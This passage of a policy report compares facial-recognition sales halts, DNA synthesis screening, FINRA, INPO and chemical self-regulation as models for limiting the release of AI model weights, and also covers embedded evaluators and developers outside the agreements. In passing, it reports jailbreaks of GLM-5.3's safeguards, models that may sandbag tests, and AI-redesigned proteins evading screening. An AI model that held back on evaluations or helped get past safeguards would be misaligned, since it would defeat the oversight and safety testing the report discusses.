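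All three were under pressure. A Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd two weeks earlier, and protests had spread across the country. A study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, described by Consumer Reports, had also found that IBM's software had an error rate of almost 35% for darker-skinned women and less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* adds that civil society groups and investors had pressed Amazon for years to stop selling to the police.

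There is no public evidence that the companies agreed to act together, so these look like parallel decisions, which antitrust law generally allows. Smith did call IBM's decision important (City AM's *Microsoft trumps Amazon in refusal to sell facial recognition software to police*). He also said that the three companies' steps would achieve less unless others took similar ones (Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM* (2020)).

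### What happened to police use

Amazon said it hoped a year might give Congress enough time to act. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Democrats had put limits on facial recognition into a police reform bill, including a ban on federal officers using it with body cameras. The House passed the bill in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate never did. Five years after the announcements, Congress had passed no general law on police use of the technology. Some states and cities set their own limits, though Virginia and New Orleans soon relaxed theirs.

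On 18 May 2021, with no law imminent, Amazon indefinitely extended its halt on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, according to the ACLU (2021), a civil liberties group. The extension is evidence against the claim by the campaign group Fight for the Future, quoted in Axios' *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology* (2020), that the halt was "nothing more than a public relations stunt". But the halt probably cost Amazon very little. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon, one of Rekognition's best-known police users, paid about $7 a month for its searches.

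Gaps in the promises became clearer later. Days after Smith spoke, the ACLU published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency that his statement about police departments did not clearly cover. In January 2024, a Justice Department list showed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon responded that its halt applied only to face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, and that Rekognition had many other features. In 2023, IBM signed a contract for a British government biometrics system that included face matching, which the company said was not general-purpose facial recognition. None of these cases clearly broke a promise, but they show how much a company can do within a promise that it wrote and interprets itself.

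Other suppliers kept selling facial recognition, so officers who wanted it could still get it. Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs it collected online, told the BBC in 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches with its software. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 20 of 42 agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition systems. Neither figure shows how use changed after June 2020, so police use might have grown faster if the three companies had stayed in the market.

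### A common protocol for DNA orders

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, often online. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a fragment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London. The fragment was 78 base pairs, or letters, long, out of the virus's 185,000, and he had taken scientific advice to keep it harmless. The story still embarrassed the industry, in which many companies did not screen their orders.

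*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how suppliers responded. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. A group of German suppliers then drafted a code under which human experts would examine suspicious orders. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automated check against a preselected list, which would have been faster and cheaper. Critics said it would work less well than the screening many companies already did, and the two companies had withdrawn it by September. In November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol also required human review.

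This episode is encouraging for an agreement on weights, whose members would also be tempted to choose the cheapest test. Competitors settled on the stricter of two methods although no law required it. It helped that many suppliers were already using the stricter method, so critics could easily show that the new one was worse.

Under the protocol, members compare every order against public databases and a shared database of regulated pathogens. An expert reviews each match, and the company then fills the order, investigates the customer further or refuses. Members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*. The protocol therefore limits who can buy a dangerous sequence rather than withholding it from everyone. The closest equivalent in AI is staged access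 to a closed model.

Members could agree on this line partly because governments had already drawn much of it. The shared database contains sequences from pathogens on official control lists. Suppliers find it much harder to judge an unlisted sequence that might still be dangerous. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that official definitions of a "sequence of concern" were so open to interpretation that companies could assess the same risk differently. AI developers would face this harder problem from the start, since no government publishes a list of models too dangerous to release.

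### Coverage and cost

The five founders produced about 80% of all synthesised genes, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members (EBRC, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*, 2022), including companies in China. A later estimate by Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, still put the members' share at 80%. She concluded that about one order in five probably goes unscreened.

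Screening coverage looks worse when measured by suppliers instead of sales. In *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outside observers can identify. Many of the others operate in countries whose governments have not yet addressed screening. If the consortium accounts for 80% of sales, someone who approached five suppliers, chosen at random in proportion to their sales, would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of reaching at least one non-member. Some non-members do screen, so the chance of reaching a supplier that doesn't would be lower.

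Members pay experts to review matches, so suppliers that skip this work can charge less. The burden has grown because DNA has become cheaper while experts' time has not. Members have still kept the system going for 17 years. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this is because screening offers some protection from liability, and because every company knows that a disaster traced to synthetic DNA would damage the whole industry's market. Newer tools have also reduced the cost of the computer search. SecureDNA, which began at MIT, and the nonprofit IBBIS offer free screening software.

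AI developers share the second motive to some extent, since a catastrophe involving an open model would probably bring strict rules for everyone. But a developer that withholds its best model may lose the main thing that attracts its users, whereas a DNA company that refuses a suspicious order loses one sale, usually a small one.

### How well screening works

The consortium tests a company's screening when it applies to join, but EBRC found in 2022 that members faced no further tests after joining. *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, an article in The Scientist by an employee of a DNA supplier, calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system".

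Outsiders have since tested this screening. In May 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies, including 12 IGSC members, were willing to supply disguised pieces of DNA from which a skilled person could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. The consortium said that its members had screened correctly and that the study was misleading, because the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories. That is a fair defence of the customer checks, but it doesn't show whether the same companies would have recognised the pieces if a stranger had ordered them.

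In October 2025 a team that included scientists from Microsoft and two DNA suppliers showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software missed them. The team also helped develop a patch, and the patched software flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders. Suppliers could apply the patch to their next order. An AI developer that found a similar weakness in its release test could fix the test, but not the weights it had already published.

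### Government rules after years of voluntary screening

The US government issued guidance on screening in 2010, a year after the consortium's protocol. The guidance was voluntary, and some in the industry thought it weaker than what they already did. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but President Trump revoked it in May 2025 and ordered a replacement within about three months.

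The White House took 18 months to replace the policy, issuing the new one on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check every order of 50 or more letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test the suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

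The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost 18 years after the consortium's founders published their protocol. It still does not cover privately funded buyers, though bills to include them, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, were pending in November. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, says that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules apply only in the United States and leave out the many DNA-printing machines already in laboratories.

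Large suppliers have supported binding rules, and major US companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market. This is partly self-interest, because a law would make their cheaper rivals pay for screening too. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) support such a law in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* but warn that it could entrench large companies. They think public standards and a competitive market in screening services would reduce that risk.

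### Which features carry over to weights

| | Facial recognition | DNA screening | A limit on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or parallel choice | Three separate decisions | A protocol that members commit to follow | A promise between developers |
| Clarity of the line | Simple, but each company interpreted its own | Clear for regulated pathogens, disputed beyond them | Depends on an agreed test of capability |
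| Reversibility | A company could stop or resume sales at any time | A supplier cannot recall DNA but can refuse the next order | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Outside suppliers | Kept selling to police | About a fifth of the market | One equivalent release defeats the limit |
| Government backing | Companies asked for a law that did not come | Guidance from 2010, binding on some buyers from 2026 | No government sets a common limit |

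The DNA consortium is the better model for drafting an agreement because competitors in several countries, including China, have adopted one written standard and kept it for years. Mehta and Hopkins report that BGI and Tsingke, two major Chinese suppliers, take part although China has no national screening policy. The consortium's weakness is that it doesn't regularly test companies after they join. AI developers could avoid this by having an outsider test every model before release.

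Amazon and Microsoft both expected a law to replace their promises on facial recognition. Developers that agree to withhold weights until Congress acts should decide in advance what happens if it does not. Amazon could extend its halt easily, but a developer that depends on open releases would find each extension harder.

Partial coverage is worth much less for model weights than for DNA orders. A member that refuses a DNA order may report the attempt to the FBI, and the buyer still has to find a careless supplier. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* recommends keeping buyers uncertain about which suppliers are careless. Screening 80% of DNA orders therefore makes an attack harder. Withholding four out of five equivalent models would hardly inconvenience an attacker, who could use the fifth.

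Government purchasing also gives the US less influence over AI developers than over DNA suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so foreign suppliers have good reason to meet American conditions. The US government could likewise refuse to buy AI services from developers that publish models above a threshold. That might influence Microsoft or Google, but a developer that gives its weights away and has no US government customers would lose no sales.

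Better DNA screening would also reduce the potential harm from open weights. Someone who used a published model to plan a biological attack might still need to buy DNA, and the supplier could stop the plan by refusing the order. This slightly weakens the case for withholding weights over biological risks, though Gronvall notes that people can also modify DNA without ordering it from scratch. Hacking involves no similar purchase that a supplier could screen.

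## Whether a self-regulatory organization could enforce the limit

A self-regulatory organization asks more of its members than the DNA consortium does. It writes rules for its members, inspects their compliance and punishes violations, often under a government agency's supervision. Such a body could probably enforce a limit on releasing weights among American developers, but only if Congress required them to join and a public agency had final authority over its decisions.

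### Brokers, reactors and chemicals

Brokerages must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit body, to trade securities in the United States. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how FINRA enforces its rules on more than 3,000 firms. FINRA examines their operations, investigates suspected violations, and can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. A barred firm must close because it has nowhere else to register. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, supervises FINRA's rules and hears appeals, and the losing side can then go to a federal court.

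Self-regulation has failed at times. Bernie Madoff ran his fraud from inside a FINRA member firm. In 1994, researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market hardly ever quoted prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. FINRA's predecessor oversaw the market and had missed this apparent collusion among the competitors it was meant to police. The SEC responded by requiring more public members on the predecessor's governing board.

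US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) without any statute after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and every utility with a nuclear plant now belongs, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. INPO's staff inspect each plant together with engineers from other utilities. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the outlet that the process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

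INPO keeps its reports confidential and increases pressure on companies in steps. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, it can take an unsolved problem to a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives. Its rating of a plant also affects the plant's insurance premiums. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. He adds that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, in effect makes reactor owners insure one another, so each has a financial reason to want the others inspected.

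AI developers could not copy this quickly. Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, until senior executives agreed to strengthen it. Many utilities also had their own territories and lost no customers by helping a neighbour. INPO has always had the backing of the NRC, which has the legal power to close a plant. When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

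A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by the end of the decade the US chemical manufacturers' association had launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but they reported their own progress, did not have to let an outsider check it, and faced no real penalty from the association if they fell behind.

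King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' factories with those of companies that had not joined. Using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the chemicals that US factories release, they gave more toxic chemicals more weight and judged each factory against others of similar size in the same industry. Members improved more slowly on this measure than outsiders, whereas they would have improved faster if the programme had worked. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain "without explicit sanctions".

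Companies chose whether to join, so the result does not prove that membership made any of them pollute more. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses adverse selection, in which the companies with the most to hide are the most eager to join, and free riding, in which members benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. He also told the Duke University newspaper that the whole industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The association could therefore take credit for a fall in pollution that would probably have happened without it. A self-regulatory body for model weights could likewise take credit for weights being withheld when most of its members were closed developers that had never meant to publish them.

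By 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited the study with directly helping to improve the programme. He finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

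Companies comply with FINRA and INPO because they can hardly make money outside them, inspectors can see what they do, a bad finding has consequences, and a public regulator can step in. By contrast, a company could leave the chemical industry's Responsible Care program and keep selling chemicals.

### Punishment without a supervisor

An industry body that punishes people without a regulator's backing also risks an antitrust suit. Harold Silver ran two Texas brokerages that did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but had private telephone lines to firms that did. The Exchange ordered its members to remove the lines without giving Silver notice, a reason or a hearing.

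In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the removal of a nonmember broker's private wire connections to Exchange members as a boycott that the Sherman Act would normally forbid. The Exchange argued that federal securities law required it to police its members. The Court accepted that this duty could excuse some restraints, but not one imposed without giving the broker a chance to answer the charges. It also noted that the SEC then had no power to review the decision, and suggested that the case might have been different if it had. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the Exchange's fixed commissions stand because the SEC supervised them.

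Fair procedure can be enough to protect a self-regulatory body from an antitrust claim where a statute already supports the body. In *Max L. Cowen v. New York Stock Exchange* (1967), a man who said the Exchange had forced his dismissal lost his antitrust claim. He had known the charges against him and admitted that they were true.

If the Frontier Model Forum decided that an outsider's open-weight model had failed a biological test, and its members with cloud businesses stopped hosting it, those members would be in a weaker legal position than the Exchange, because no statute requires the Forum to police anyone. A hearing would help but might not be enough to protect them. The Supreme Court has since said, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), that expelling a member without a hearing is not automatically illegal unless the group controls something competitors need, as the largest cloud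 companies may well do.

### Proposals for an AI body

Most proposals for a self-regulatory AI body date from 2026. Under one earlier plan, California's SB 813 of 2025, a state commission would license private organizations to verify AI companies, and the companies would gain some protection from liability in return. Thomas objects that companies could decline to take part. In April he proposed that Congress require the leading developers to join a supervised body built on the Frontier Model Forum.

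Google adopted the FINRA structure in a June policy paper. On 14 July Demis Hassabis called for a US-led standards body on the same model (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Independent technical experts would review models, the industry would pay, and government laboratories would help design tests for cyber and biological threats (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan. The administration circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). The September White House accord relies instead on auditors that each company hires.

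Critics have different objections to a self-regulatory organization for AI. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, thinks such bodies cannot replace public oversight and would give them only a narrow role. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries more about the White House controlling a regulator and prefers independent standards and audits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees merit in accredited evaluators but warns against simply copying FINRA. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls the paper's earlier charge that these bodies are an unaccountable "administrative state inside the administrative state", but supports one for AI because federal rulemaking is so slow.

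The constitutional objection, which the Washington Legal Foundation makes in an August article (WLF 2026), applies most directly to weights. Courts do not let a private body exercise government power without government control. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. FINRA's harshest penalty may therefore need government approval, and so might an order blocking the release of weights.

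### A version for weights

Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed plan for a self-regulatory organization. The plan covers frontier models in general, so it would need several changes to enforce a limit on releasing weights.

Thomas would initially require membership of anyone who maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and let the supervising agency replace this threshold with a capability test later. A limit on releasing weights should use the capability test from the start, since a developer can distil a dangerous skill into a smaller model. Large developers could be members that vote and pay fees, while anyone planning to publish a model that scored high enough on a quick first screen would have to submit it for full testing.

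A self-regulatory body would need its own staff to test models. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so fifty would cost $50 million, which is small compared with FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion. He would fund the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to stop paying. The testers would remove a model's filters and fine-tune it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would also need to update the tests often to cover new attack methods. FINRA can make minor rule changes at once, which the SEC can reverse within 60 days, and a similar procedure would suit these updates.

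Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, and enforcement staff to be separate from the people who design the tests. A panel of only independent governors should decide whether weights can be released, because every industry governor would be judging a competitor. The supervising agency would confirm a refusal, and the developer could appeal to a court but would have to keep the weights private in the meantime.

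In Thomas's example, a laboratory deploys a model without finishing its biological tests, and the self-regulatory organization suspends the model. Suspension has no effect once people have downloaded the weights, so the penalty has to threaten the developer's other business, for example by barring it from selling access to any model in the United States.

Exclusion could change the incentives of two of the three hypothetical developers in the discussion of cheating. These two would gain from publishing, and each still earned 6 per period after a breach. If exclusion cut that to zero, the developer that sells access but would gain from an open release would comply at a discount factor of at least 8/18, or 0.44, instead of 0.67. The developer that depends on open releases, which would not comply at any discount factor without exclusion, would comply at a discount factor of at least 14/18, or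 0.78. Both figures assume that the other developers respond after one period and that the developer earns all its money where the body can exclude it. The second assumption is not true of a company such as Moonshot.

Members could also insure one another, as reactor owners do. If six developers split the cost of any attack traced to a published model equally, each would want the other five inspected. But each would pay for only a sixth of the damage its own model caused, so the pool would have to charge risky publishers more, much as nuclear insurers use INPO's ratings to set premiums.

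Thomas would have member developers elect the industry governors. If four of six members earned most of their revenue from closed access and voted together, they could win every industry seat and leave open-weight developers without one. Reserving some seats for developers that publish weights would prevent this. A hosting company or a hospital that runs open models could also take one of the independent seats.

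Under his plan, companies that deploy open weights would have to follow the supervisor's rules without taking part in the body, and foreign developers would have no vote. The supervisor would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests. American companies could deploy only those models, and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. These rules could keep a dangerous model out of hospitals and banks, but a criminal who had downloaded it would ignore them.

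Congress would have to pass a law to make membership in a self-regulatory organization compulsory and exempt the organization from antitrust suits. Thomas suggests starting sooner with a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act. The voluntary organization could write tests and train inspectors, and the government could buy AI services only from companies that met its standards. But a developer that wanted to publish its weights could still leave.

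### Whether embedded evaluators are the inspectors

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR would get access much like an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

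For METR's first report from inside Anthropic, in November, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, held some fifteen interviews and took no payment. The team estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A competitor asked to give up a release because of such a report would have to trust METR's account of much of the evidence. A virus test result might be less likely to be redacted, since it does not obviously fall into the categories Anthropic gave as examples.

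OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to see whether models could secretly work against their developers (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of these projects examines whether a novice could fine-tune a model and use it to make a virus.

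Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic had said much the same about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and added that nobody had settled how to pay for the work.

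Enforcing a limit on releasing weights may require less access than these critics want. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because an AI system can do damage inside a company long before release. That is a strong argument about loss of control, but the harm from open weights starts with publication, so a thorough test of the finished model before release would catch much of the danger. Inspectors would still want training records, since a model may recognise a test and hold back, or a developer may have trained it to score low.

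Neither company has given up control over the arrangement. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many friends at Anthropic. He says an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. More independent evaluators would solve that problem, but they would still need the company's permission to do their work. A FINRA examiner does not need a broker's permission to come back next year, and can start a case that ends with the broker out of business. METR can publish a critical report, but Anthropic decides whether to change anything.

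## Developers outside the agreements

A body that could punish every American developer would still have no power over Moonshot, which publishes the strongest open weights. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. Moonshot has not signed the Seoul commitments, the White House accord or the Paris Call. Several other Chinese developers and some American ones have not signed the Seoul commitments either.

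### Who has joined

Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories come from outside the United States. The first sixteen companies included Zhipu, G42, TII, Naver, Samsung and Mistral. On 7 February 2025 the British government added Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to MLex (2025). The UK and Republic of Korea governments list no later additions, so DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent have not signed.

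Signing has not been a good guide to how a company behaves. A December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three Chinese signatories among the companies that had not published the safety framework they promised. In August 2026 one of the three, Zhipu, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete, working attacks on software by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Moonshot, which never signed, was meanwhile removing hacking data from its next model.

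Most of the smaller Western developers that publish weights are also outside the agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reports that Arcee AI, Reflection and Black Forest Labs signed the July letter defending open weights. None of the three is on the Seoul list, though Black Forest Labs signed the Paris Call. Thinking Machines, also missing from the Seoul list, has published Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, according to Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*.

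*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Ai2, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Marin as developers that release their training data and code as well as their weights. An agreement that covered only weights would not cover the data and code, which anyone with enough computing power could use to train an equivalent model. This matters little for now, because these groups' models are well below any threshold that the leading developers would be likely to choose.

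### Why Moonshot and others publish

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Willison (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot at first offered it only through its website and API but promised to release the weights by 27 July. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests but trailed Claude Fable 5. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* said the model would bring open models the closest they had been to the frontier since DeepSeek R1, and noted that Moonshot had far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI.

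When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a closed model that had been available for 64 days, compared with 95 days for K3. Moonshot had deliberately limited the newer model's hacking ability, so this is some evidence that a developer can limit one dangerous capability and stay competitive overall. It is only one model, however, and a general index may give hacking little weight.

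Giving away such a model can make business sense for a company as short of computing capacity as Moonshot, though Moonshot did not answer Scientific American's questions about its reasons. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Heads of Chinese laboratories said there that they had faced no government pressure to close their weights, and they described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business one. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the laboratories depend increasingly on revenue from abroad.

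Alibaba's experience shows what a developer can gain over time by publishing its weights. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. She describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. A company that withheld its best weights for a year would risk losing those users to developers that kept publishing.

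Payment is less likely to persuade DeepSeek to withhold its weights. Graylin and colleagues describe it as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model. Its value rests on its reputation as a national champion and on expected state support. Compensation for lost sales might persuade Moonshot, but DeepSeek would lose prestige, which is difficult to replace with money.

Some Western companies also defend open release at the frontier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote when he promoted the July letter that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models." Nvidia has signed the Seoul commitments, so a company can hold this view and still promise to manage severe risks. The view is harder to reconcile with a fixed limit that keeps the best open models behind the closed ones.

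### Invitations, distrust and government policy

Some developers may be outside the agreements because they were not invited. The White House accord was between an American president and American companies, and the Frontier Model Forum has no startup members. The Seoul commitments were more open. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) hoped in January that more Chinese firms would sign them at the Paris summit, and two did so just before it began. There is no public record of whether the British or Korean governments approached DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, or of any of these companies refusing.

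The Chinese participants who spoke to Graylin and colleagues were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. They most often asked for the United States to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several also argued that if Americans cared about safety, they would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because a laboratory short of chips is more likely to cut back on testing. This argument is self-serving, but thorough testing does take computing power.

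A Chinese developer would have further reason to be suspicious if American closed-model companies set the threshold. Even if Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, Zhipu could hardly accept Anthropic as the judge of its next release.

The Chinese government's position is mixed. President Xi Jinping promoted open source and AI as a public good at the Shanghai conference. In the same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering export controls on advanced models, after discussing with technology companies whether to restrict foreign access to the most capable ones. Graylin and colleagues could not tell whether the laboratories were uninformed, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded. By late October China had new export controls on AI, which the Beijing-based safety group Concordia AI judged in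 its *AI Safety in China* were "not the end of open weight".

### What Chinese developers have promised at home

Several of the companies missing from the Seoul list have made similar promises in China. In December 2024 the country's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the commitments closely mirror the Seoul text. A summary of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) also names Baidu and Huawei as signatories. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research. None of these promises sets a capability threshold above which a company must withhold its weights.

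A revised version followed in July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reports that the revision added the prevention of frontier AI risks and international cooperation on safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed institute that helps run the alliance, said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice.

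CAICT has assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. But Chinese tests mainly check whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious use. An American developer might therefore learn little from a Chinese certificate about whether a model could help someone make a virus.

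The China Media Project thinks observers should judge Chinese companies more by their actions than by their promises. The record partly supports this. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading American developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. DeepSeek's December policy compares quite well with these frameworks, although it also lacks numerical thresholds.

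### Signs of withholding in 2026

Chinese developers delayed several releases in the spring. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) counted six unreleased models in early April, including Zhipu's GLM-5.1, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. It found the companies' explanations strikingly similar, as each said its model needed more work and would be open later. The delays are weak evidence of a change in policy, because Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

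The stronger signs came in the autumn, when Moonshot set a limit on hacking ability and DeepSeek put in writing its conditions for withholding weights. So far, Chinese developers have delayed releasing weights, weakened models before release and kept some models closed for commercial reasons. None is known to have permanently withheld the weights of its strongest model because they were too dangerous.

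### How far open models trail

An agreement's value depends on how soon an outsider would publish an equivalent model, and estimates of that lag vary widely. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag grows by one day each day until somebody publishes a better open model, which is why K3.1 Pro's figure had risen from 64.

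*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) covers only hacking. The best open model on its index was GLM-5.3. The paper was published in October, before K3.1 Pro came out, but including that model might not have changed the result much, since Moonshot had curbed the model's hacking ability.

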